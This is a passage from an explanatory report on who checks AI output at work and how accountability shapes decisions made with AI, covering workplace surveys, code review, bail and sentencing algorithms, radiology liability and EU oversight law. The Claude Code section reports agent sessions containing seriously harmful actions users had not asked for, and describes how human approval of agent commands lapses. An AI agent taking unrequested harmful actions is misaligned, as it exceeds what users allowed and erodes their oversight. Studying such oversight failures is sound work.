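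Juniors might also learn by checking the AI's work, though Catalini and colleagues assume in their model of eroding expertise that they cannot learn this way. None of these studies trained people mainly to check AI work and then counted how many errors they caught.

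## Workplace records and surveys: who does the checking

Unlike most experiments, workplace records and employee surveys can track AI output after it leaves the person who produced it. They suggest that people who use AI do much of the checking themselves, leave some of it to colleagues, and often let output through with little or no checking. How much of each occurs is uncertain, because time records rarely separate checking from other work and surveys rely on people's own estimates.

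### Taking on more at one technology company

Aruna Ranganathan, a management professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student there, studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the office two days a week and interviewed about 40 employees. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

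Laura Counts writes in the university's account of the study that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. People used AI to attempt more, so it didn't free up time.

Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' description of a typical day. People wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off. They felt they were making progress, but the work also involved continual switching of attention, "frequent checking of AI outputs" and a growing number of unfinished tasks. Willison, a software developer, recognises the pattern. He gets a lot done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

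Because these employees chose to do more, the study is consistent with the idea that AI amplifies what people can do, but it is evidence against the expectation that they will then have less to do. In the earlier time account, doubling the output also used up the time that AI had saved. When people take on a wider range of tasks, they can also create work for specialists. For example, if a designer starts to write code, an engineer may have to review it.

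The study cannot show how much of the change AI caused, because Ranganathan and Ye had no similar company without AI for comparison, and a company may demand more of its staff from one year to the next for other reasons. They interviewed about a fifth of the company's 200 workers, though some reports describe it as a study of all 200.

### What monitoring software can and cannot show

A much larger set of records seems to confirm that AI adds work. *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), from ActivTrak, which sells workforce analytics, covers the computer activity of 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies over three years. After people started using AI, their time on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business-management software by 94%. Time spent did not fall in any category of work. Fortune's *AI isn't reducing workloads, it's straining employees* (2026) reports increases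 of 27% to 346% across all categories.

ActivTrak measured these increases in only 10,584 people, about 6% of the 164,000 workers it analysed, by comparing their behaviour in the 180 days before and after they first used AI. News reports made the evidence look broader. *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Small, 2026), for example, presents the increases as findings from an analysis of 164,000 workers.

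A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the increases, because people often start using AI when something else about their work changes. Suppose an employee becomes a team leader in June and first tries AI that month. Her email doubles because she now has a team, but the comparison would attribute the whole increase to AI. A better test would compare people who started using AI with similar people who did not, over the same months. Work was also changing more broadly, with time spent on collaboration rising by 34% across the whole data set between 2023 and 2025.

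The increases are also hard to reconcile with the length of the working day. If every activity grew by at least 27%, and the categories covered all of a person's work, a day of 8 hours 53 minutes, the 2023 average across all employees, would grow to more than 11 hours. But the average fell to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025, while the share of employees who used AI rose from 53% to 80%. The share at risk of burnout fell by 22%. The categories may cover only part of the day, or the 10,584 adopters may differ from everyone else.

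Most employees also use AI very little. In ActivTrak's data, 57% spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or about five minutes a day. If the adopters used AI this little, it could hardly have doubled their time on email. Altemus (2026), in *Moving Beyond the Hype*, reports that among 120,620 users ActivTrak followed until mid-2026, AI was still rarely a deep part of their work.

A rise in weekend work is the finding that best matches Ranganathan and Ye's observations. Productive time on Saturdays increased from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, although ActivTrak does not link this increase to AI. Software of this kind can record an hour spent in a document or an inbox, but not whether the person was writing or checking what an AI had written.

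### No change in Danish hours or pay

Stronger evidence on total hours comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to be useful. They linked the answers to administrative employment records and compared changes in hours and pay between chatbot users and non-users over the same period. They also used differences between employers' AI policies, which makes it less likely that the result reflects what kind of person chooses to use a chatbot.

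*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports no effect on recorded hours or earnings, and its updated estimates rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. In a 37-hour week, 2% is about 44 minutes. According to the abstract, the result also holds for heavy users, people in early-career jobs and workers who reported large gains from AI.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, describes widespread new tasks and reported productivity benefits. According to a summary of the paper, nearly one in five users saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot. At workplaces that supported AI use, one in five users had taken on entirely new tasks, including drafting content with AI, fitting AI into existing work and reviewing its output.

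*AI at Work* (2026), a more recent survey by the consulting firm BCG, suggests much larger savings. In it, 42% of regular AI users without managerial duties said they saved at least a full workday each week. Even if the other 58% saved nothing, the average would be about 3.4 hours, or 9% of a 37-hour week. If people had used that time to work less, a change of that size should have been visible in the Danish records.

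Several things could explain why the records and the self-reports differ. People may fill the time they save with other work, as employees did at the technology company. They may also overestimate the saving, as the developers in METR's study did when they believed AI had made them faster. The Danish results date from before coding agents became common, while BCG surveyed people in 2026. Official records can also miss work that salaried staff do in the evening.

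Humlum and Vestergaard's result is evidence against a large change in total paid hours in either direction, at least with early chatbots, but not against a shift in who does the checking. If a junior employee saves five hours on drafts and a manager spends five more on reviews, both may still record a 37-hour week, because the junior fills the time with other work and the manager drops other work or works late without recording it.

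In BCG's survey, 60% of leaders said they saved at least a workday each week, compared with 42% of frontline employees. The gap could mean that leaders pass checking down to their staff, do more of the reading and writing that AI handles well, or are more inclined to report success.

### Time spent checking one's own output

Researchers can use surveys to ask workers directly about checking. For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. Glean, which sells workplace AI tools, runs the institute that published the survey. Ranganathan is one of the authors.

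Respondents estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the researchers' term for the work of making AI usable. Only about a third of those 6.4 hours went to checking.

| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing its mistakes | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

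Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* says that more than half of the 11 hours people estimated they saved goes back into work such as checking. That is right only if they left this work out of their estimates. Suppose an analyst used to spend five hours on a report and now spends three, including an hour of checking. She might say that AI saved her two hours, which already accounts for the checking. Subtracting that hour would count it twice.

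Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) attributes much of the lost time to AI that lacks a company's own information. Glean also has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it sells software that connects AI to that information.

People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, while those who benefited least spent 33%. Hinds and colleagues count checking important output as a productive part of botsitting. Careful checking may have improved the results, or people with harder and more valuable tasks may have had more to check.

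Other polls, collected in Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, give very different figures. Foxit sells document software, Workday sells software for managing staff and finances, and Sage sells accounting software.

| Sponsor and respondents | Time saved a week | Time spent checking or repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Foxit, executives | 4 hours 36 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
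| Foxit, other users | 3 hours 36 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Workday, employees | 1 to 7 hours for 85% of them | 37% of the time saved |
| Sage, finance professionals | Not reported | 15 hours or more for 48% of them |

By Foxit's figures, executives save a net 16 minutes each week and other users lose 14. Both differences are too small to mean much when people are estimating from memory. Workday's figure covers correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output, so it excludes time spent checking output that turns out to be fine.

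Sage's figure of 15 hours is about seven times the 2.2 hours of supervision that Hinds and colleagues report. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Sage asked about a broad range of verification activities. Finance professionals checked figures before AI too, so only the increase is work that AI has added. But they may have more reason to check, because they have to justify the accounts to other people. In Sage's poll, 71% of finance leaders said they would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not give a readable explanation of its reasoning.

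These surveys all found that AI users commonly spend hours each week checking and fixing its output. They do not show whether AI saves time overall, which timed trials measure better. When users check the AI's output themselves, the person who gains from the fast draft also does the extra work, which is the assumption behind the bicycle analogy.

### Checking that falls to colleagues

Open-source software projects keep unusually good records of who proposes each change and who reviews it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used these records in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* to study the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code.

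Copilot's preview version, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written mainly in others, from a year before the release to a year after. If both groups would have changed in the same way without Copilot, any difference between their trends is the effect of Copilot.

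Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more new lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also had to make 2.4% more follow-up changes before the code met the project's standards.

The effects differed between groups of contributors. The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests but made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code). The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The view that AI tools shift work onto the people who answer for decisions predicts this pattern.

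However, the increase in reviews was small. A core contributor had been doing about 166 reviews a year, so a 6.5% increase adds roughly ten. Xu and colleagues estimate that the same person made 164 fewer commits. The extra reviews could explain that whole drop only if each took as long as about 16 commits. The other reviews may also have become slower, but the records don't show this because they count reviews, not the time spent on them.

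The increase in reviews is also uncertain. In the main comparison, the number of reviews rose by about 6% more among core contributors than among others, with an interval from −1% to 14%. The evidence that core contributors spread their reviews over more projects is somewhat stronger.

The drop in commits has another possible cause. Xu and colleagues chose core contributors by how much they had written before Copilot arrived. Some were probably coming off an unusually busy year and would have written less in the next one anyway, just as some quiet contributors would have written more. Comparing core contributors in the languages Copilot supported with those in the languages it did not would remove this effect, but the equation for the main comparison has no separate term for the second group. The rise in reviews is harder to explain this way, since people would probably have reviewed less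 after a busy year too.

Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot, and the 2021 version was far weaker than current agents. They cite a conflicting study by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which access to Copilot shifted developers from managing projects towards writing code. Chen and Stratton found that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents, which suggests that the shift towards review may continue with newer tools.

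Outside software, most evidence comes from the people who receive the work. In September 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab published a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees. According to Accounting Today, 40% said that in the previous month they had received "workslop", AI-generated content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task.

About 40% of the poor AI work passed between colleagues of equal rank, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% went from managers to their teams. Most of it therefore does not go from staff to managers. But there are fewer managers than staff, so each manager may still receive more of it. If one employee in nine is a manager, 11% of employees receive the 18% that comes from staff, plus whatever managers send one another.

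The survey is better evidence that the problem is common than that it takes up much time, because someone who received one bad report counts the same as someone who received twenty. Recipients also had to judge whether AI had produced the content, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's own weak writing.

In Hinds and colleagues' survey, the category for other work, which includes cleaning up after AI, averages only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) a week. This may understate the burden, because the researchers divided up only the time that people spend interacting with AI. A manager who spends an hour correcting a report that a colleague wrote with AI may never open an AI tool, so that hour may not appear in the figures.

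Drawing on an industry panel and conversations with organisations in New Zealand, Tate and Yang describe a much bigger change. In their account, a document's creator used to do about 80% of the work and the expert reviewer 20%. With AI, the creator does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it.

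These shares can reverse without reviewers working more. Suppose a creator used to spend eight hours on a document and the reviewer two. If AI cuts the creator's time to half an hour and the reviewer still spends two hours, the split goes from 80/20 to 20/80. The reviewer's load grows if each draft needs more correction or if more drafts arrive. Four documents, for example, would take the creator two hours and the reviewer eight.

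Tate and Yang report that AI tools both amplify human judgement and shift work onto the people who answer for decisions. They heard about overloaded experts who burn out and often leave. They give no measurements of hours, so their account shows how work can shift but not how often it does. One senior manager at a multinational told them the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the company kept its output the same, each remaining engineer would answer for four times as much work.

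### Output that people let through

Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go", as Tate and Yang put it. Glean's survey gives some idea of how common this is. Hinds and colleagues report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", their term for passing on AI work that they have not reviewed, do not fully understand or could not defend. But the 69% also includes people who admit to other things, such as using unapproved AI tools or blaming AI for their own mistakes, so it may include some who check all of their AI work.

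41% of respondents sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and 12% admit to passing on output they believe is wrong, although the two groups may overlap. Neither figure measures the share of all AI work that goes unchecked, since someone who does this once a year counts as much as someone who does it every day. People may also be reluctant to admit it, which would make the true figures higher.

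The broad definition also distorts comparisons between tools. In Glean's figures, 92% of Claude users admit to at least one of these behaviours, compared with 34% of Microsoft Copilot users. Glean suggests that people may trust more capable tools too much. But part of the gap may exist simply because more employers supply Microsoft's tool, so fewer of its users break a rule by using it.

The coding agent Claude Code can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

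A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested how well people notice dangerous commands. It recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through their sessions, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline in attention is much like the one Bainbridge described in people who watch machines.

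The testers were not working on their own projects and would not have had to repair any damage, so developers who answer for a system might do better. Anthropic also published these figures to support a change to its own product. In the new default, auto mode, a program approves or blocks commands, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous ones in the same test. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user had not asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

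Many users had already stopped checking individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the software not to ask again about a common type of command. An earlier Anthropic study found that people do this more as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. They seem to supervise the agent occasionally instead of approving every step.

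People still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which code to write. This may help explain why they reject so many plans and so few commands, since a plan is easier to compare with what they want.

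The same study gives some support to the bicycle analogy. Each instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject ended in a verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when a session goes well.

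People still need to check the finished work after they turn off approval for each command. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although people who adopt it may be more productive anyway. At Nuro, one of the companies that use it, agents work overnight and leave finished changes for engineers to review in the morning. If each review takes as long as before, 25% more pull requests means 25% more review time. The reviewer also will not have seen any of the steps that produced the code.

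## How accountability and liability change decisions made with AI

People who answer for a decision have more reason to check an AI's advice than most laboratory volunteers do. When Shaw and Nave gave participants pay and feedback, they rejected wrong advice more than twice as often. But people who fear blame can also protect themselves without improving the decision, for example by preferring the mistake less likely to get them into trouble. Research on pilots, tennis umpires, judges and mock jurors includes examples of both effects.

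### Whether accountability makes people check

Much of the early research used simulated flying. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

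The aid improved students' average result but caused errors that unaided students rarely made. On average, students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But they missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid, and followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces the errors people make when using automated aids. Some participants in a simulated flight task were told they would have to justify their strategies and results. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that these participants overlooked fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and did better overall. The benefit appeared when people had to answer for their overall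 performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so a manager who mainly asks reviewers how many documents they have cleared should not expect the same result.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar effect among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who had to answer for their performance.

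Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because professionals already feel accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel responsible.

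Checking was also easy in the student experiments. Students could tell whether the aid was right by looking at a gauge that was never wrong. Accountability can make people more likely to look, but it doesn't give them the knowledge or time to find a false claim in a 50-page report.

### Umpires who changed their mistakes

Professional tennis offers a rare chance to see how experts behave when a machine can expose their errors in public. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, show where the ball had landed. Officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, and if it showed that a call was wrong, the stadium saw the correction on a large screen.

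Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could therefore check officials' original calls in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

When officials wrongly call a ball in, Hawk-Eye's correction usually decides the point. When they wrongly call it out, the call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

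After review was introduced, officials called more of the close balls in. The comparison adjusts for the ball's speed and position, the score and the type of match.

| Official calls | Change after review arrived |
|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls, ball up to 20 mm outside the line | 8.6 percentage points more, from about 25% |
| Mistaken "out" calls, ball up to 20 mm inside the line | 4.1 percentage points fewer |
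| All mistakes, ball within 100 mm of the line | 1.1 percentage points fewer (interval about −2.7 to 0.5) |

When a machine could catch their mistakes, officials were about as accurate as before, or slightly more accurate, on calls within 100 millimetres of the line. But they shifted towards the kind of mistake that was easier to correct and away from the kind that could lead to a dispute.

Their behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye publicly overturned a call, officials became less likely to make the same mistake on later close calls. This shift was about 9 percentage points larger for each overturned "out" call than for each overturned "in" call. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

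The evidence is not conclusive, because nearly all the tournaments without review took place before those with it. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift in errors was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. The study also cannot separate fear of embarrassment from learning, since Hawk-Eye may have shown umpires that they were calling too many balls out.

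Whether the shift was an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Players left many errors unchallenged, and review corrected only 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls near the line. If all the remaining mistakes do equal harm and corrections have no drawbacks, the umpires' change in behaviour raises the value of review by about 32%. If a remaining mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the change lowers the value of review.

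A hospital that uses AI to look for missed tumours could see a similar shift. Radiologists who know that the software will expose a missed tumour, but not an unnecessary biopsy, have a reason to order more biopsies. They would miss fewer tumours, but their caution would put more patients through biopsies they didn't need.

Almog and colleagues also cite experiments in which people used AI less when others could see them using it. In one, workers whose evaluators could see how much they relied on AI also performed worse. People may check AI's advice more carefully if they are accountable for the result, but they may ignore good advice if they have to answer for having used a machine.

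### A recommendation that shares the blame

Hawk-Eye could make an umpire's mistakes more embarrassing, but an algorithm that recommends a decision in advance may make mistakes less embarrassing, because the person who follows it can point to the recommendation if the decision turns out badly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this on bail decisions in Kentucky.

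After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. The officer could tell the judge whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

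The way the state calculated risk did not change. If judges cared only about the prediction, telling them what to do with it should have made no difference. In Albright's model, judges also care about criticism. A judge sets money bail when

P(detention) × D < P(misconduct) × M,

where P(detention) is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and D is what that costs the judge. P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant would reoffend or miss court if released without bail, and M is the criticism the judge would then face.

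Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and D is 2, so money bail has an expected loss of 1. The defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct after release, and M is 8, so leniency has an expected loss of 1.6, and the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to be lenient halves the criticism, the expected loss from leniency falls to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant and the prediction are the same.

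Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a comparison group. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Among those close to the high-risk boundary, the share rose by 6.2 points, from 16%.

Part of this increase could reflect better information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely for defendants near the boundary. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low risk without a checklist.

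This is good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Nobody measured how much criticism judges expected. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the law, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. In another version of the abstract, Albright describes the results as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which allows for these explanations.

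If following a recommendation does protect decision-makers from blame, disagreeing with one also becomes riskier. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed people. Critics objected in part that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. A decision-maker in such a case faces something close to Woods's double bind, because they have the authority to overrule the machine but a strong personal reason not to.

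### Judges who set the advice aside

Protection from blame does not always lead people to follow a tool's advice. Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep the lowest-risk quarter of those bound for prison from going there. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentencing before and after the change. Judges responded to the scores. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers report longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no clear fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

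According to the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), incarceration in the state did not fall overall either, even though judges had been explicitly told that the scores were meant to reduce it.

Judges departed from the recommendations in a consistent way, often being lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider a 19-year-old less culpable than a 40-year-old. A judge who overrides a score for this reason may still have read the risk correctly. The score predicts future crime, but the judge must also decide what punishment is fair, which is payoff judgement.

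Other overrides are harder to defend. In bail decisions, the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which gives a clearer standard for comparison. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the judges who did worse chose which cases to override no better than at random. All the judges had the same formal responsibility, but only a few improved decisions by overruling the algorithm.

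More public scrutiny did not solve this problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same economists, studied bail judges facing a contested election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. More defendants stayed in jail as a result, but rates of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Soon after the vote, the judges returned to normal. They seem to have used the algorithm as protection when they could have lost their jobs over a released defendant's crime.

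Judges who do not find a tool useful may ignore it. In an interview study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 23 judges and court officials in one US state called a sentencing tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. A recommendation is unlikely to protect a judge from blame if nobody expects the judge to read it.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

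When doctors fear blame, they often fear a malpractice claim. Few lawsuits over AI-assisted diagnosis have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist worked without AI. In others, an AI also examined the scan and either missed the problem or found it.

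When the radiologist missed the brain bleed without using AI, about 56% of participants sided with the patient. About 73% did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, the share was about 50%, but the difference from 56% could easily be chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it "with no AI in the first place."

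In this experiment, agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little or no protection, and disagreeing with a correct AI made a verdict against the radiologist more likely. If a radiologist dismissed 1,000 AI warnings and was wrong about 10 of them, all 10 patients sued, and real juries decided in the same proportions, the radiologist would lose about seven cases. Without the AI's warnings on record, the radiologist would lose between five and six cases for the same 10 mistakes.

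That increase gives radiologists a reason to order tests they consider unnecessary. In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists kept false alarms down by dismissing most of the program's strongest warnings. Radiologists worried about how a jury would see each dismissal might have dismissed fewer of them.

Jurors judged radiologists less liable when they were told how often the AI was wrong, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If an AI marks many healthy scans as abnormal, a radiologist has good reason to dismiss a warning, but a juror who sees only the one correct warning does not know that.

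A follow-up experiment, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), varied how the radiologist used the AI. All 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke whose CT scan showed a brain bleed. The AI flagged the bleed, but the radiologist missed it, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again after seeing the AI's result.

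Participants were 22 percentage points less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had looked twice. With about 141 people reading each version, the true difference could be between about 10 and 34 points. The second look protected the radiologist but did not help the patient, who had the same missed bleed and the same injury in both versions.

In practice, a second look might also catch some bleeds. But a hospital that requires two looks at every scan to lower its legal risk uses more of its radiologists' time. At 2 extra minutes per scan, 60 scans a day would take 2 more hours. Some or all of the time the AI saves could go into creating evidence of care.

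These experiments leave out much of what happens in court. Participants read a short description instead of hearing expert witnesses, did not discuss the case with other jurors and knew from the start that the patient had suffered harm. The experiments can show which facts make people more likely to blame a doctor, but not how many doctors will lose lawsuits.

### Blame for following and for refusing

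Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance* that hospitals and courts expect nearly superhuman judgement from doctors, who are supposed to accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, often without any way to tell which it is. Doctors look negligent if they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

Every professional who takes advice faces some version of this problem, as when a family doctor disagrees with a specialist. AI differs because it can give an opinion on every case, leaves a record of each opinion, and usually cannot be questioned in court about its reasons. A human specialist also shares the responsibility, as Woods pointed out.

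Doctors probably risk more blame for rejecting an AI's advice than for accepting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted its advice received less blame than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting its advice and giving standard treatment did not reduce blame in the same way.

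Following the AI's advice therefore looks safer than rejecting it, at least when the advice is conventional. This gives cautious doctors an incentive to defer, which would increase automation bias. Skitka and colleagues found the opposite effect when they made people justify their decisions, but their participants could defend a decision only by pointing to instruments that were always right. Doctors have no such instruments, and their best defence may be that the AI agreed with them.

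### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it can take the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator's blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

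One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them. Elish describes a similar pattern after Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected and handed control to pilots with little practice flying manually at high altitude, the kind of failure Bainbridge had described in 1983.

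A person is a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for harm they lacked the means to prevent. The radiology experiments show the blame more clearly than the lack of means. About half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake, but the radiologist had the scan, the training to read it and the authority to overrule the AI. Blaming the radiologist for missing a visible bleed therefore does not necessarily protect the AI.

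In the follow-up experiment, participants blamed the radiologist less for the same outcome when the radiologist had taken more care. They did not simply blame the nearest person, which is evidence against a strong version of Elish's idea. In Tilo's report on safety documents, workers put more blame on leaders and safety teams than on ordinary employees. Kentucky may be an example of blame moving away from the decision-maker altogether, if judges followed the recommendation because it protected them from criticism.

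Elish's idea fits better where people have formal control but no practical chance to use it. Cummings describes American missile crews in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. They had confusing displays and too little training, and their system shot down two friendly aircraft. The consultant who has to sign 60 AI-drafted reports in a day faces a milder form of the same problem, with more than ten seconds for each report. The idea fits less well for a lawyer sanctioned for filing invented citations, who could have looked them up.

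Cummings also describes a "moral buffer", which affects how users feel rather than how others see them. An interface can make consequences seem remote and the computer seem in charge, so users feel less responsible. Adding more people may not help, because people tend to make less effort in a group and may treat the computer as another member. If the buffer and the crumple zone occur together, a reviewer checks less because the machine seems to be in control, but the reviewer still takes the blame when it fails.

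### What European law asks of an overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess credit or help judges. The developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

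- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override its output, and
- stop it safely.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

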